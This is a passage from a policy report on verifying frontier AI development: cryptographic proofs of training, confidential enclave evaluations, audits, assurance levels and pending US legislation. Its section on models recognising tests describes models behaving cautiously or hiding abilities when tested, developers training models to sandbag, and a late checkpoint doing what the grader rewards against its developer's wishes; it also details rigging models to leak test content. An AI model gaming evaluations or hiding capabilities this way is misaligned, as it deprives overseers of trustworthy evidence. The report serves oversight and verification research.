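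Proofs covering the training of all of a model's weights exist only for far smaller models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite one that takes about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an old image recognition model. Their own system instead proves how well a finished checkpoint scores on text the auditor picks, so the proof takes the same time however long training took. But this tests only the finished model, and many different training runs could produce the same score.

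### A blueprint for frontier training

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that this overhead comes from how existing systems work and that a different design could avoid it. Their blueprint combines zero-knowledge proofs with commitments and sampling. The developer commits to the model's design, starting weights and data, and its chips hash selected intermediate results from every layer at every step. A network tap separately hashes the messages between servers, so the developer can't invent a consistent set of records for a run that never took place.

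The auditor then picks a step, and the developer repeats it on ordinary chips. The proof covers only a random sample of the numbers in the result, and shows that each sampled number follows from the committed inputs under the chips' own rounding rules. With 4,605 sampled numbers, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the numbers is about 10<sup>−20</sup>. If the error affects only one number in 10,000, the chance of missing it rises to about 63%, so the blueprint, like replay, is weak against small changes.

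The blueprint projects that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. Most of that is the cost of making training exactly repeatable, estimated at 1.6–8.2% from a 7-billion-weight model and eight chips. Large runs often split individual layers across several chips, and making that repeatable currently wastes 64–89% of the bandwidth between them. The blueprint relies on new software to fix this.

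Nobody has built the full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to change the weights, for a model with at least a million weights. If that fails, they would have to redesign the whole protocol. The blueprint doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models like the K2 flagship that use only some of their weights for each token. The blueprint is a good reason to doubt that the thousandfold overhead is permanent, but 36 months looks optimistic.

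| Method | Largest model in the tests | Extra cost | Who else sees the weights and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion weights | From 1.3% | The checker |
| Exact replay (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million weights | A full repeat of the run if challenged | The auditor |
| Gradient comparison (Su and colleagues) | 4 billion weights, few of them trained | 14.3% | The auditors |
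| Replay in an enclave (Jin and colleagues) | 14 billion weights | 11–28%, plus the checks | Nobody, if the enclave is secure |
| Zero-knowledge fine-tuning (systems in Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion weights, few of them trained | About 1,000 times the training step | Nobody |
| Zero-knowledge blueprint (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Not built | 2–10%, projected | Nobody |

### Rules that these proofs could enforce

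The size of a run is the easiest thing to prove. In the blueprint, each proof includes a running total of FLOP and shows that the total is within the limit the developer committed to. The regulator sees the total but not the model's design. This would be much better than an estimate that may be 30% off. The rules must also require every run to start from random weights generated from a known seed. Otherwise a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended.

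A developer can also prove that it included required data, such as a set of safety examples. If it commits to 10 billion documents using a tree of hashes, it can use about 34 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte, to show that a particular document is in the set. A replay or proof of the relevant segment of training then shows that the run used that document.

Proving that banned data is absent is harder. If a program checks 3,000 random documents and finds nothing banned, the regulator can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the documents are banned, which here could still be 10 million documents. A trusted machine could search every document, but a developer might disguise the banned ones. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code written to fool replay as an open problem.

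Rules could also cover the training method. Shavit's examples include a limit on the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning, and a rule that a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning on code must stay below a set score on a test. But the model generates its own training data during reinforcement learning, so the developer can't commit to the data beforehand. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol from Choi and colleagues doesn't work in this case. A developer could commit to each batch of attempts as soon as the model produces it, but the regulator would still have to check that the declared model really produced them. Since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, this is probably the most serious gap in the existing methods.

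None of these methods can show whether a model is dangerous. A developer can follow every rule about data and computing and still end up with a model that helps people break into computers, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from its training records. A valid transcript can also leave out important history, such as the training of a larger model that generated the training data.

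They also can't show that the developer had no other training runs. Shavit's chip logs were meant to reveal any others, and without those logs the regulator has to rely on compute accounting instead.

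## Can a secret model be tested without either side giving up its secrets?

A verified training record shows how a developer built a model, but somebody still has to test the model to find out what it can do. The developer wants to keep the weights secret during the test, and the evaluator wants to do the same with the questions. Otherwise the questions could end up in the training data, by accident or on purpose, and the model would then score well without being any safer. Questions about weapons or computer attacks may also be dangerous to share, and a government's questions may be classified.

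Evaluators usually send their questions through the developer's programming interface, where the developer can read them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that, by their reading, found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Developers can promise not to store the questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write on Google's behalf that such promises have long kept outside tests confidential, but an evaluator cannot check. Developers almost never give evaluators the weights instead, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights to keep a test secret.

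### A confidential test, step by step

A secure enclave can hold both secrets at once. Designs differ in detail, but a test goes roughly like this:

1. The developer commits to the weights, and the evaluator commits to the questions and the scoring program.
2. A fresh enclave starts up, creates a new pair of keys, and attests to its software and its public key.
3. Both sides check the attestation and approve the software. Each then encrypts its files so that only this enclave can open them.
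4. The enclave opens the files, compares their hashes with the commitments, and runs the test.
5. The enclave releases the agreed score, with a signed statement that links the score to the hashes of the weights, the questions and the scoring program.
6. The enclave shuts down and destroys its keys.

The signed statement prevents the developer from later attaching the score to a different model, and the evaluator from claiming to have asked different questions. Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off but should have no other special powers.

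The third step is the hardest, because the code can be secret too. A developer's software for running a model may reveal the model's design. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, lets either side black out parts of its code. So that the evaluator can approve code it can't read, a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of those functions can send data out of the enclave.

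### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined first tried this kind of test in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the small, public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the government's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the rest of the time was spent writing and approving the code. The evaluator could see the model's full design, which a company with a secret model would not accept.

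*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran 500 prompts from each of three tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The enclave had no AI chip, so it produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. It also had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed the model by storing each weight in 4 bits. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full model. The enclave can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but a regulator would still have to decide whether the compressed model's score is good enough evidence about the original.

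Newer enclaves that include AI chips are much faster. In June 2026, Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight AI chips. A year earlier, Schnabl and colleagues had noted that enclaves could not yet spread work over several AI chips. The enclave made ordinary use of GLM-5.1 about 7% slower, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a report for Tinfoil, which provided the enclave platform.

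Pour Demain also wanted to record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. With the recording tools attached, the enclave's overhead rose to 33%. Software normally saves the chip's instructions for producing a token and replays them in one go, but the recording tools disable this shortcut. The chip then has to communicate with the main processor far more often, and inside an enclave every exchange needs encryption. Even without an enclave, the tools raised the running time from 0.45 to 1.57 seconds in one comparison. Better software could limit the slowdown to the layers the evaluator wants to study.

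The first test with real secrets on both sides took place in the summer of 2026. Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, into an enclave with a single Nvidia H100. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits, supplied prompts that no model had processed before. They came from an industry safety test called AILuminate and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers, and that AVERI gave Google a confidential report but published no score. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts.

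Trask and colleagues put the enclave's overhead below 5%, based on Nvidia's measurements, and say that most of the work is now in legal agreements and code review. As recently as January, *Frontier AI Auditing* had said that such methods needed to become much more efficient before they would be viable for frontier models. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of verification researchers, describes current enclaves as generally impractical for the most powerful models because their weights take up several terabytes.

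The Gemini pilot also required AVERI to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. Removing Google's proprietary code from the model's software would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect everything that ran. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together to break it, but here the cloud company was Google, which was not supposed to see the questions. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

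A regulator could require the use of a neutral cloud company, but the developer would then have to send its encrypted weights to a data centre it doesn't control. The physical attacks that researchers published in 2025 would then be a risk for the developer instead of the evaluator. Common standards might spare each pair of organisations from negotiating everything from scratch, and NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on research meant to inform voluntary standards.

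### Testing without trusting a chip

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result from their secret inputs without revealing them to anyone, and it doesn't need an enclave. In one version, each party splits every secret number into random parts. A developer might split a weight of 12 into 45 and −33 and give the evaluator only the −33, which on its own reveals nothing about the 12. Each side computes with the parts it holds, and they combine their results only at the end. The parties can add secret numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and running a language model requires such multiplications at every layer.

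Another version uses encryption that lets a computer add and multiply numbers without decrypting them. The evaluator encrypts the questions, the developer runs the model on them without being able to read them, and only the evaluator can decrypt the answers. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, announced on 30 November that the company Belfort runs Llama 3.1 8B this way at two tokens per second. The best academic prototypes are less than a twentieth as fast. At Belfort's speed, 500 answers of 300 tokens each would take about 21 hours, while the ordinary AI chip in Schnabl and colleagues' comparison would need 12 minutes. Encryption alone also doesn't show which model the developer ran.

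A zero-knowledge proof lets a regulator check that an answer came from the weights the developer committed to, without seeing those weights. But the developer has to run the model on the unencrypted questions to produce the proof, so it sees what the regulator asks. One system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to check it, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. At that rate, proving one answer to each of 500 questions would take about 54 hours. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many computers can work on it at once. Each layer's proof is about 7 kilobytes for layers as wide as those in the smallest GPT-2.

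The lightweight method checks only a random sample of the calculation. Committing to the calculation takes milliseconds, and checking a proof takes about 12 milliseconds. But each proof, about 3.4 megabytes in size, includes some of the model's weights, so an evaluator who asks for enough proofs will gradually collect the model.

| Method | Does the developer see the questions? | Does the evaluator see the weights? | Does it show which model answered? | Speed |
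|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with AI chips | No, if the enclave is secure | No, if the enclave is secure | Yes | About 5–7% slower in ordinary use |
| Computing on encrypted data | No | No | Not by itself | 2 tokens per second (8 billion weights) |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | Yes | 388 seconds per proof (7 billion weights) |
| Lightweight sampled proof | Yes | A few per proof | Yes, with some chance of error | Milliseconds |

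Only the enclave is practical for a large confidential test today. Zero-knowledge proofs may be more useful after release, when the developer sees customers' questions anyway. Researchers at the May workshop thought proofs for frontier models could keep up with the models in the coming years.

### Is this the model that passed?

A good score offers little assurance if the developer then releases a different model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest checking that an enclave runs the same weights and code in the test and in deployment. Schnabl and colleagues show how the developer could also serve its customers from an enclave that hashes the weights as it loads them and stops if the hash differs from the one in the signed test statement. Each answer would come with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and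 the score.

This would require the developer to run its whole service in enclaves, but companies have commercial reasons to do so, since customers want their questions kept private. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing such a service. Public logs can preserve the attestations, so an auditor could check months later which code ran on a given day. But that same month, a researcher planted fake secrets in questions to AI companies and watched for anyone who used them, and the reseller OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves.

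A regulator could also spot-check an ordinary service by opening a customer account under another name, asking a few hundred questions, and having a trusted machine with the committed weights answer them again. If the developer uses a different model for 1% of answers, 300 randomly timed questions have a 95% chance of getting at least one answer from that model. The check fails if the developer recognises the regulator's account or sends only certain customers to the other model. The two sets of answers can also differ because of rounding and random choices even when the developer uses the committed model, though a researcher at the May workshop presented a prototype that deals with this.

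Some techniques try to detect a change in a model's weights from its answers alone, but *Frontier AI Auditing* says that researchers need to better understand these techniques' limits. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype that signs each output in a way that ties it to particular weights.

A developer can remove a safety filter or rewrite the model's standing instructions without changing the weights, so the fingerprint should cover all three. Even a minor update changes the fingerprint, so regulators would also need a rule for which updates require a new test. Otherwise, developers would have to repeat the test every time they fixed something.

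### How much a score gives away

A test of 500 questions, each marked right or wrong, has 501 possible scores, so one score carries at most 9 bits of information. The K2 flagship's weights amount to about 6 trillion bits. Even if every score revealed as much as possible about the weights, extracting them all would take almost 700 billion tests.

Small secrets can leak much sooner. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even a model's size can be highly sensitive, and a dishonest scoring program could report it as part of the score. A score with 15 decimal places could carry about 50 bits of information. The developer should therefore read the scoring program or limit what its hidden parts can do, and both sides should agree in advance how to round the score.

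A developer can also use scores to learn about the test. It could submit a rigged model that answers every question badly unless one of them mentions smallpox. A high score would reveal that the test covers smallpox. More elaborate rigging could extract up to 9 bits per run, so 100 runs could reveal up to 900 bits, enough to identify many of the subjects. If the enclave rounds scores to the nearest 10%, only 11 results are possible, so each run reveals at most 3.5 bits. Evaluators should also limit the number of runs and replace the questions regularly.

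Activations reveal much more than scores do, because a single layer can produce thousands of numbers for each token. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators with access to activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct some of a model's internal parameters, or even its weights. Pour Demain's design therefore restricts and monitors the data that leaves the enclave. An evaluator could analyse the activations there and take away only a conclusion, but would have to know in advance what to look for.

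### When a person has to judge

A fixed list of questions suits an enclave well, but skilled testers often choose their next question after noticing something odd in an answer. An enclave can support this if both sides approve a chat program beforehand and the developer lets the answers out to the tester, as Google did with AVERI. But a tester who wants to run new code has to get it approved first. If each approval took 27 minutes, as in the 2024 pilot, approving the code for 50 ideas would take more than 22 hours. A test that needs the open internet can't run in a sealed enclave.

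The need for human judgement also limits what cryptography can do. Some claims about secret data can be checked only by consulting an outside source, such as an expert or a laboratory. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method can work for all such claims.

A hypothetical drug company that claims to know a molecule that passes every laboratory test can illustrate their argument. The real test results are in a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test, filled in at random. A dishonest company could choose any molecule, pretend that its row shows a pass in every column, and send exactly the messages an honest company would send. A buyer can catch the lie only by looking up that row in the real table, which requires knowing the molecule the company wants to keep secret.

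The proof uses the random oracle model, in which the outside source's answers are random but never change. In that model, the result holds even if both sides can compute for much longer than the original task took, and even if the buyer is allowed to learn something about the secret, but not enough to work out a complete valid answer. It also covers debate, a proposed form of oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. But the theorem shows only that some claims can't be checked privately. It doesn't settle whether a particular medical claim could be, because a doctor's judgements aren't random.

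Chiesa and colleagues also get around the problem by having the outside source sign each of its answers. A zero-knowledge proof can then cover any claim of this kind, and checking the proof takes little computing. The only cryptographic assumption is that nobody can find two files with the same hash. The buyer must also trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key safe, and the signer sees whatever it judges.

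The theorem doesn't cover automated tests, because a program can do all of the scoring. If an expert must judge whether an answer about a virus is dangerous, the regulator can either read the answer too or rely on the expert's signed judgment. AVERI's staff had much the same role in the Gemini pilot as this expert.

### Models that recognise a test

Keeping questions secret stops a model from memorising them, but an unfamiliar question can still look like a test. A model that detects a test may behave more cautiously than it would with a real user, or hide an ability. A developer could also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills. Petrie and colleagues say that making tests robust against this is a very difficult open problem. Checking the developer's records for such training might help, but they think this is also very hard to do while keeping the records private.

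Testing several checkpoints may reveal more than testing only the finished model. In a proposal summarised by MINT Research, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, expects warning signs to appear partway through training and then disappear from view. In one scenario about breaking a promise, Apollo found that a late checkpoint from an OpenAI training run did what the grader would reward, against the developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. If a developer has already committed to its checkpoints, the regulator could choose a few to go through the same confidential test.

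Even then, the test would show only how the model behaves on the evaluator's tasks. Scher and Thiergart warn that testing science is still at an early stage, so many important properties may remain hard to verify even if the enclave works perfectly. Secrecy also makes poor tests harder to spot, because neither the developer nor the public can point out a badly written question. An evaluator could partly fix this by publishing old questions after replacing them, and the original commitment would show that the test had used those questions.

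A score also doesn't show how well the developer guards its weights, whether its staff use the model without the usual filters, or what the developer did after a bad result. A developer whose model fails could adjust and retest it until a version passes, and the signed statement for that version would look the same as one for a model that passed the first time. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol publishes each result in a public log, which would expose the earlier failures if the law required developers to use the protocol for every attempt.

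## What can auditors and officials learn inside the company?

A regulator can send its own officials into a company or rely on outside auditors. By reading records and questioning staff, they can learn things that a test score doesn't show. The weights and data can stay on the company's machines while the government receives conclusions. How far it should trust those conclusions depends on what the company let the officials or auditors examine.

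### What each kind of access adds

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't help an amateur break into a hospital's computers.

With query-only access, an auditor sends requests and reads the answers, as a customer would. If the model produces a working attack, any claim that it can't is false. Failures are harder to interpret. After 500 failed attempts, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of similar attempts would succeed, but a real attacker will try other approaches. The auditor also can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the answer.

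An auditor can measure the model's ability to carry out attacks if the developer switches off the filters and supplies a version that it hasn't trained to refuse. If this version completes 40% of the attacks and the public version completes none, only the safeguards are preventing them, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters. A low score would be more reassuring, but the auditor may have prompted the model in the wrong way, or the model may have performed below its ability.

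An auditor can examine the model's internals through a controlled interface. The auditor's programs run on the company's machines, where they can read activations and gradients but can't copy the weights. Gradients show which changes to a request would make a harmful answer more likely, so the auditor can search for an attack systematically instead of guessing. The auditor may also be allowed to train the model a little further. If training on a few hundred examples raises its score on a test of some skill from 5% to 60%, the model probably had most of that skill already.

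All these tests examine a model as it is now. Training records can show whether the developer trained it on the test questions, and how many earlier versions failed. Records of compute allocation show what else the company used its chips for. Governance files, such as release checklists and meeting minutes, show whether the company followed its own rules. If its policy requires a security review before release, the auditor can check whether one took place in time.

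Files contain only what staff wrote down, so the auditor also needs to talk to them. An engineer can explain why a test's pass mark changed the day before release, or mention a test that was left out of the summary. The auditor can ask several people separately how the company made a decision and compare their answers with the minutes. People can lie or misremember, so an interview is often most useful for showing the auditor which records to check next.

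### The case against relying on queries

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need much more than the query-only access that most outside audits of leading models relied on at the time. Access to a model's internals allows auditors to attack it more effectively, study more closely how it works and train it further. Documents, code, data and the company's own test results let them examine how the developer built the model and design better-targeted tests. The paper also calls for auditors to disclose what access they had, because a report of no problems means little without that information.

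*Frontier AI Auditing*, which reviewed the field as of December 2025, found that most evaluators still had no more access than an ordinary user. A few projects with government institutes had tried out access to internal documents and to the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Later evidence mostly supports Casper and colleagues. Apollo compared two checkpoints from an OpenAI training run, which a customer who sees only the released model could not have done. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, reported in October 2026 that three weeks of deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring revealed gaps that the company's published documents had not shown.

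The auditors needed earlier versions of a model for one result and the company's own systems for the other. Neither result seems to have required reading the weights. A regulator that has to bargain for access might therefore ask for checkpoints, records and staff before it asks for activations.

### How an accurate audit can mislead

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still reach wrong conclusions about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of AVERI, calls this an abstraction error and describes several ways it can happen.

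A company has many versions of its models, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the main model may miss the riskiest one. The company may also change the product after the audit, for example by giving the same weights a new tool or loosening a filter. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request but complete it in innocent-looking pieces across several conversations. A company with a well-defended public service may also store its weights somewhere much easier to break into.

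An auditor who tested only the models would have had no reason to look at the misconfigured test environment involved in Anthropic's four break-ins. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its chips, security and decision-making. They also want audit conclusions to expire automatically when the model or its settings change in a way that matters.

### Four levels of assurance

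Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit takes on trust from the company:

| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks. Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
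| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some access to internals; samples of logs; compute records; past incidents; interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties |
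| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Training data, weights and hardware; unannounced visits; several independent teams | Very little, mainly the chip supply chain and the cryptography | Backdoors in chips, evasion methods nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests, check that customers get the model that passed, and confirm that the company followed its release procedure. These checks would cover several of the claims a regulator most wants confirmed, including which tests the developer ran and what incidents occurred. An auditor could expect to detect unreported training runs only at AAL-3, and only with adequate compute accounting.

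Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible.

An auditor inside the company has to establish that nothing important is missing, which is hard because very small actions can have large consequences. An employee can switch off a filter in seconds or carry weights out of a data centre on a drive. An audit that was accurate in the morning can also be out of date by the afternoon, so the auditor needs continuous monitoring. Finally, as in arms control, the information that would prove a company's honesty is often the information it most needs to protect.

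The top two levels also depend on tools that aren't ready. AAL-3 calls for compute accounting backed by cryptographic records of training, and a developer could still hide a large run if a power meter were the only check. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Those dates look optimistic, since the zero-knowledge blueprint for frontier training allows about three years just to reach a deployable proof of concept.

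A domestic regulator may not need the top assurance levels. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't running an elaborate deception. That assumption is more reasonable where the law punishes false statements and employees can report them. Brundage and colleagues developed AAL-4 partly for agreements between countries such as the United States and China, where neither side could rely on that assumption.

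### Outside testing in 2025 and 2026

Governments have carried out some of the deepest outside tests. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed.

OpenAI described two examples in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025). CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of that computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Its access included versions of the models that don't refuse requests.

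This is good evidence that outsiders find problems a company's own testers miss. It is weaker evidence of what a regulator could learn from an unwilling company, because the developers chose to take part and decided what the institutes could see.

METR has worked with several developers. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risk that its models would commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. In 2026 METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, and by November it was one of the four organisations working in OpenAI's secure environment.

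The terms of such work vary widely. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate a confidential contract for each project, and some companies mention outside testers in their reports without naming them. Most assessments cover a product at only one point in time, since companies often update it without inviting the evaluators back. A regulator who reads that "external experts" tested a model may not be able to find out who they were, what they saw or whether the model has changed since.

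### The schemes now on offer

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced a voluntary accord that includes internal risk reviews and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be policing one another (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord had no deadlines until December, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by the 31st (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also set a 31 January deadline for adopting minimum internal standards, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

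Congress has three stronger proposals before it, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to do the testing, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

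| Scheme | Who checks | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor hired by each company | Hired by 31 December; no date for results | Voluntary; six companies |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal or external deployment | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release, which requires approval | Bill |
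| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Under a regime the new regulator would establish | Bill |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Periodically | Draft shown to lawmakers |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | Independent evaluators hired by developers | Every four months | In negotiation between the two chambers |
| California, SB 813 | Organisations selected by a state agency | Agency must act by January 2028 | Signed |

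The SAFE AI Act would give a government the most information. Its evaluators would test models before the company's own staff could use them, a stage that most disclosure laws barely cover. The bill has sponsors from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself". The bill's main weakness is delay. Hashim and colleagues note that the power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately, but most measures would take 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028.

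The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that a Massachusetts Senate proposal would have evaluators assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic supports the proposal, while OpenAI asked lawmakers to consider annual audits like those in Illinois and warned against fragmented oversight, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. With annual audits, a company that released a model the day after one audit could run it for a year before the next.

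The provision is part of an economic development bill and may not become law. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) explains that the House version of the bill contains nothing similar, and that the bill will expire if the two chambers can't agree by 5 January.

### Who picks, pays and hears from the auditor?

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. It may prefer one known for asking few questions, and auditors who want the work will be aware of this. Brundage and colleagues note that similar problems recur in other industries. They propose standard contracts, public registers of auditors' financial interests, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it has audited.

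California's Government Operations Agency will select and regulate verification organisations under SB 813, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. These laws should keep out unqualified auditors, but they don't by themselves prevent a company from choosing the most lenient one that qualifies. A regulator could prevent that by assigning auditors to companies.

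Payment is harder to fix. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, but an evaluator could still worry about whether the company will hire it again. Under rules of thumb in financial auditing, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees may threaten the firm's independence. Frontier AI has too few companies for those limits to work well. An auditor that served only the six signatories of the accord, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its fees from every client, so it would need other work to stay under either limit.

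Free access can create a similar dependence. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an entire AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. METR's investigation also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Few non-profits could afford such an investigation if the company under scrutiny withdrew its support, though none of this shows that METR's findings were biased.

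Government evaluators would not depend on payment from the companies they evaluate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a private one built from scratch, but that the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough experts. They also don't want one institution to hold so much power over AI, so they favour private auditors under a public body that inspects their work and can revoke their accreditation. The case for government testers is strongest while there are only a few companies to test, though officials who work inside a firm for years can grow too close to it.

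A regulator also needs to learn the audit's results. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and to regulators "in some cases", while the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. Seeing the full report only in some cases is too little for a regulator that can't see the weights or data itself, because if it receives only the summary, it is again relying on a document that the company helped to edit.

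Anthropic's draft includes a narrow duty for evaluators to warn the Commerce Department directly. As Bot Mutiny describes it, they would have to report an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. They would have 72 hours from the end of the assessment to report it, so an evaluator who noticed the danger in the first week of a two-month audit might have no duty to report it for weeks. This clause might not require an auditor to report that a company had hidden a failed test.

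Companies can also decide how far a voluntary audit goes. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups raised this limit of voluntary transparency in a letter to Senate leaders about two weeks before the accord, and argued that audits must be mandatory and independent (ARI, 2026). A legal duty would help most when an auditor asks for something the company doesn't want to show. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses a request without good reason, the auditor should assume the worst and record this in the report, as financial auditors can. A company that can dismiss its auditor has less to fear from such a finding than one that must be audited to stay in business.

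### What staff can tell a regulator

Training a frontier model takes many people, and some of them will know if the company makes a false declaration. Baker and colleagues treat interviews and whistleblower programmes as two separate layers of verification. Both could help with every part of verification, including detecting hidden data centres. Neither needs new technology, so a government could start using them with relatively little preparation.

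Interviews work best alongside records. Suppose the scheduler's log shows that 5,000 chips spent three weeks on a job called "test-7". An official can ask the engineer who started it, her manager and someone on the data team what it was for. If they are covering up an undeclared run, they have to agree on a story that also fits the storage records and the electricity bill. Honest people give inconsistent answers too, so a contradiction is a reason to look further, not proof of a violation. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

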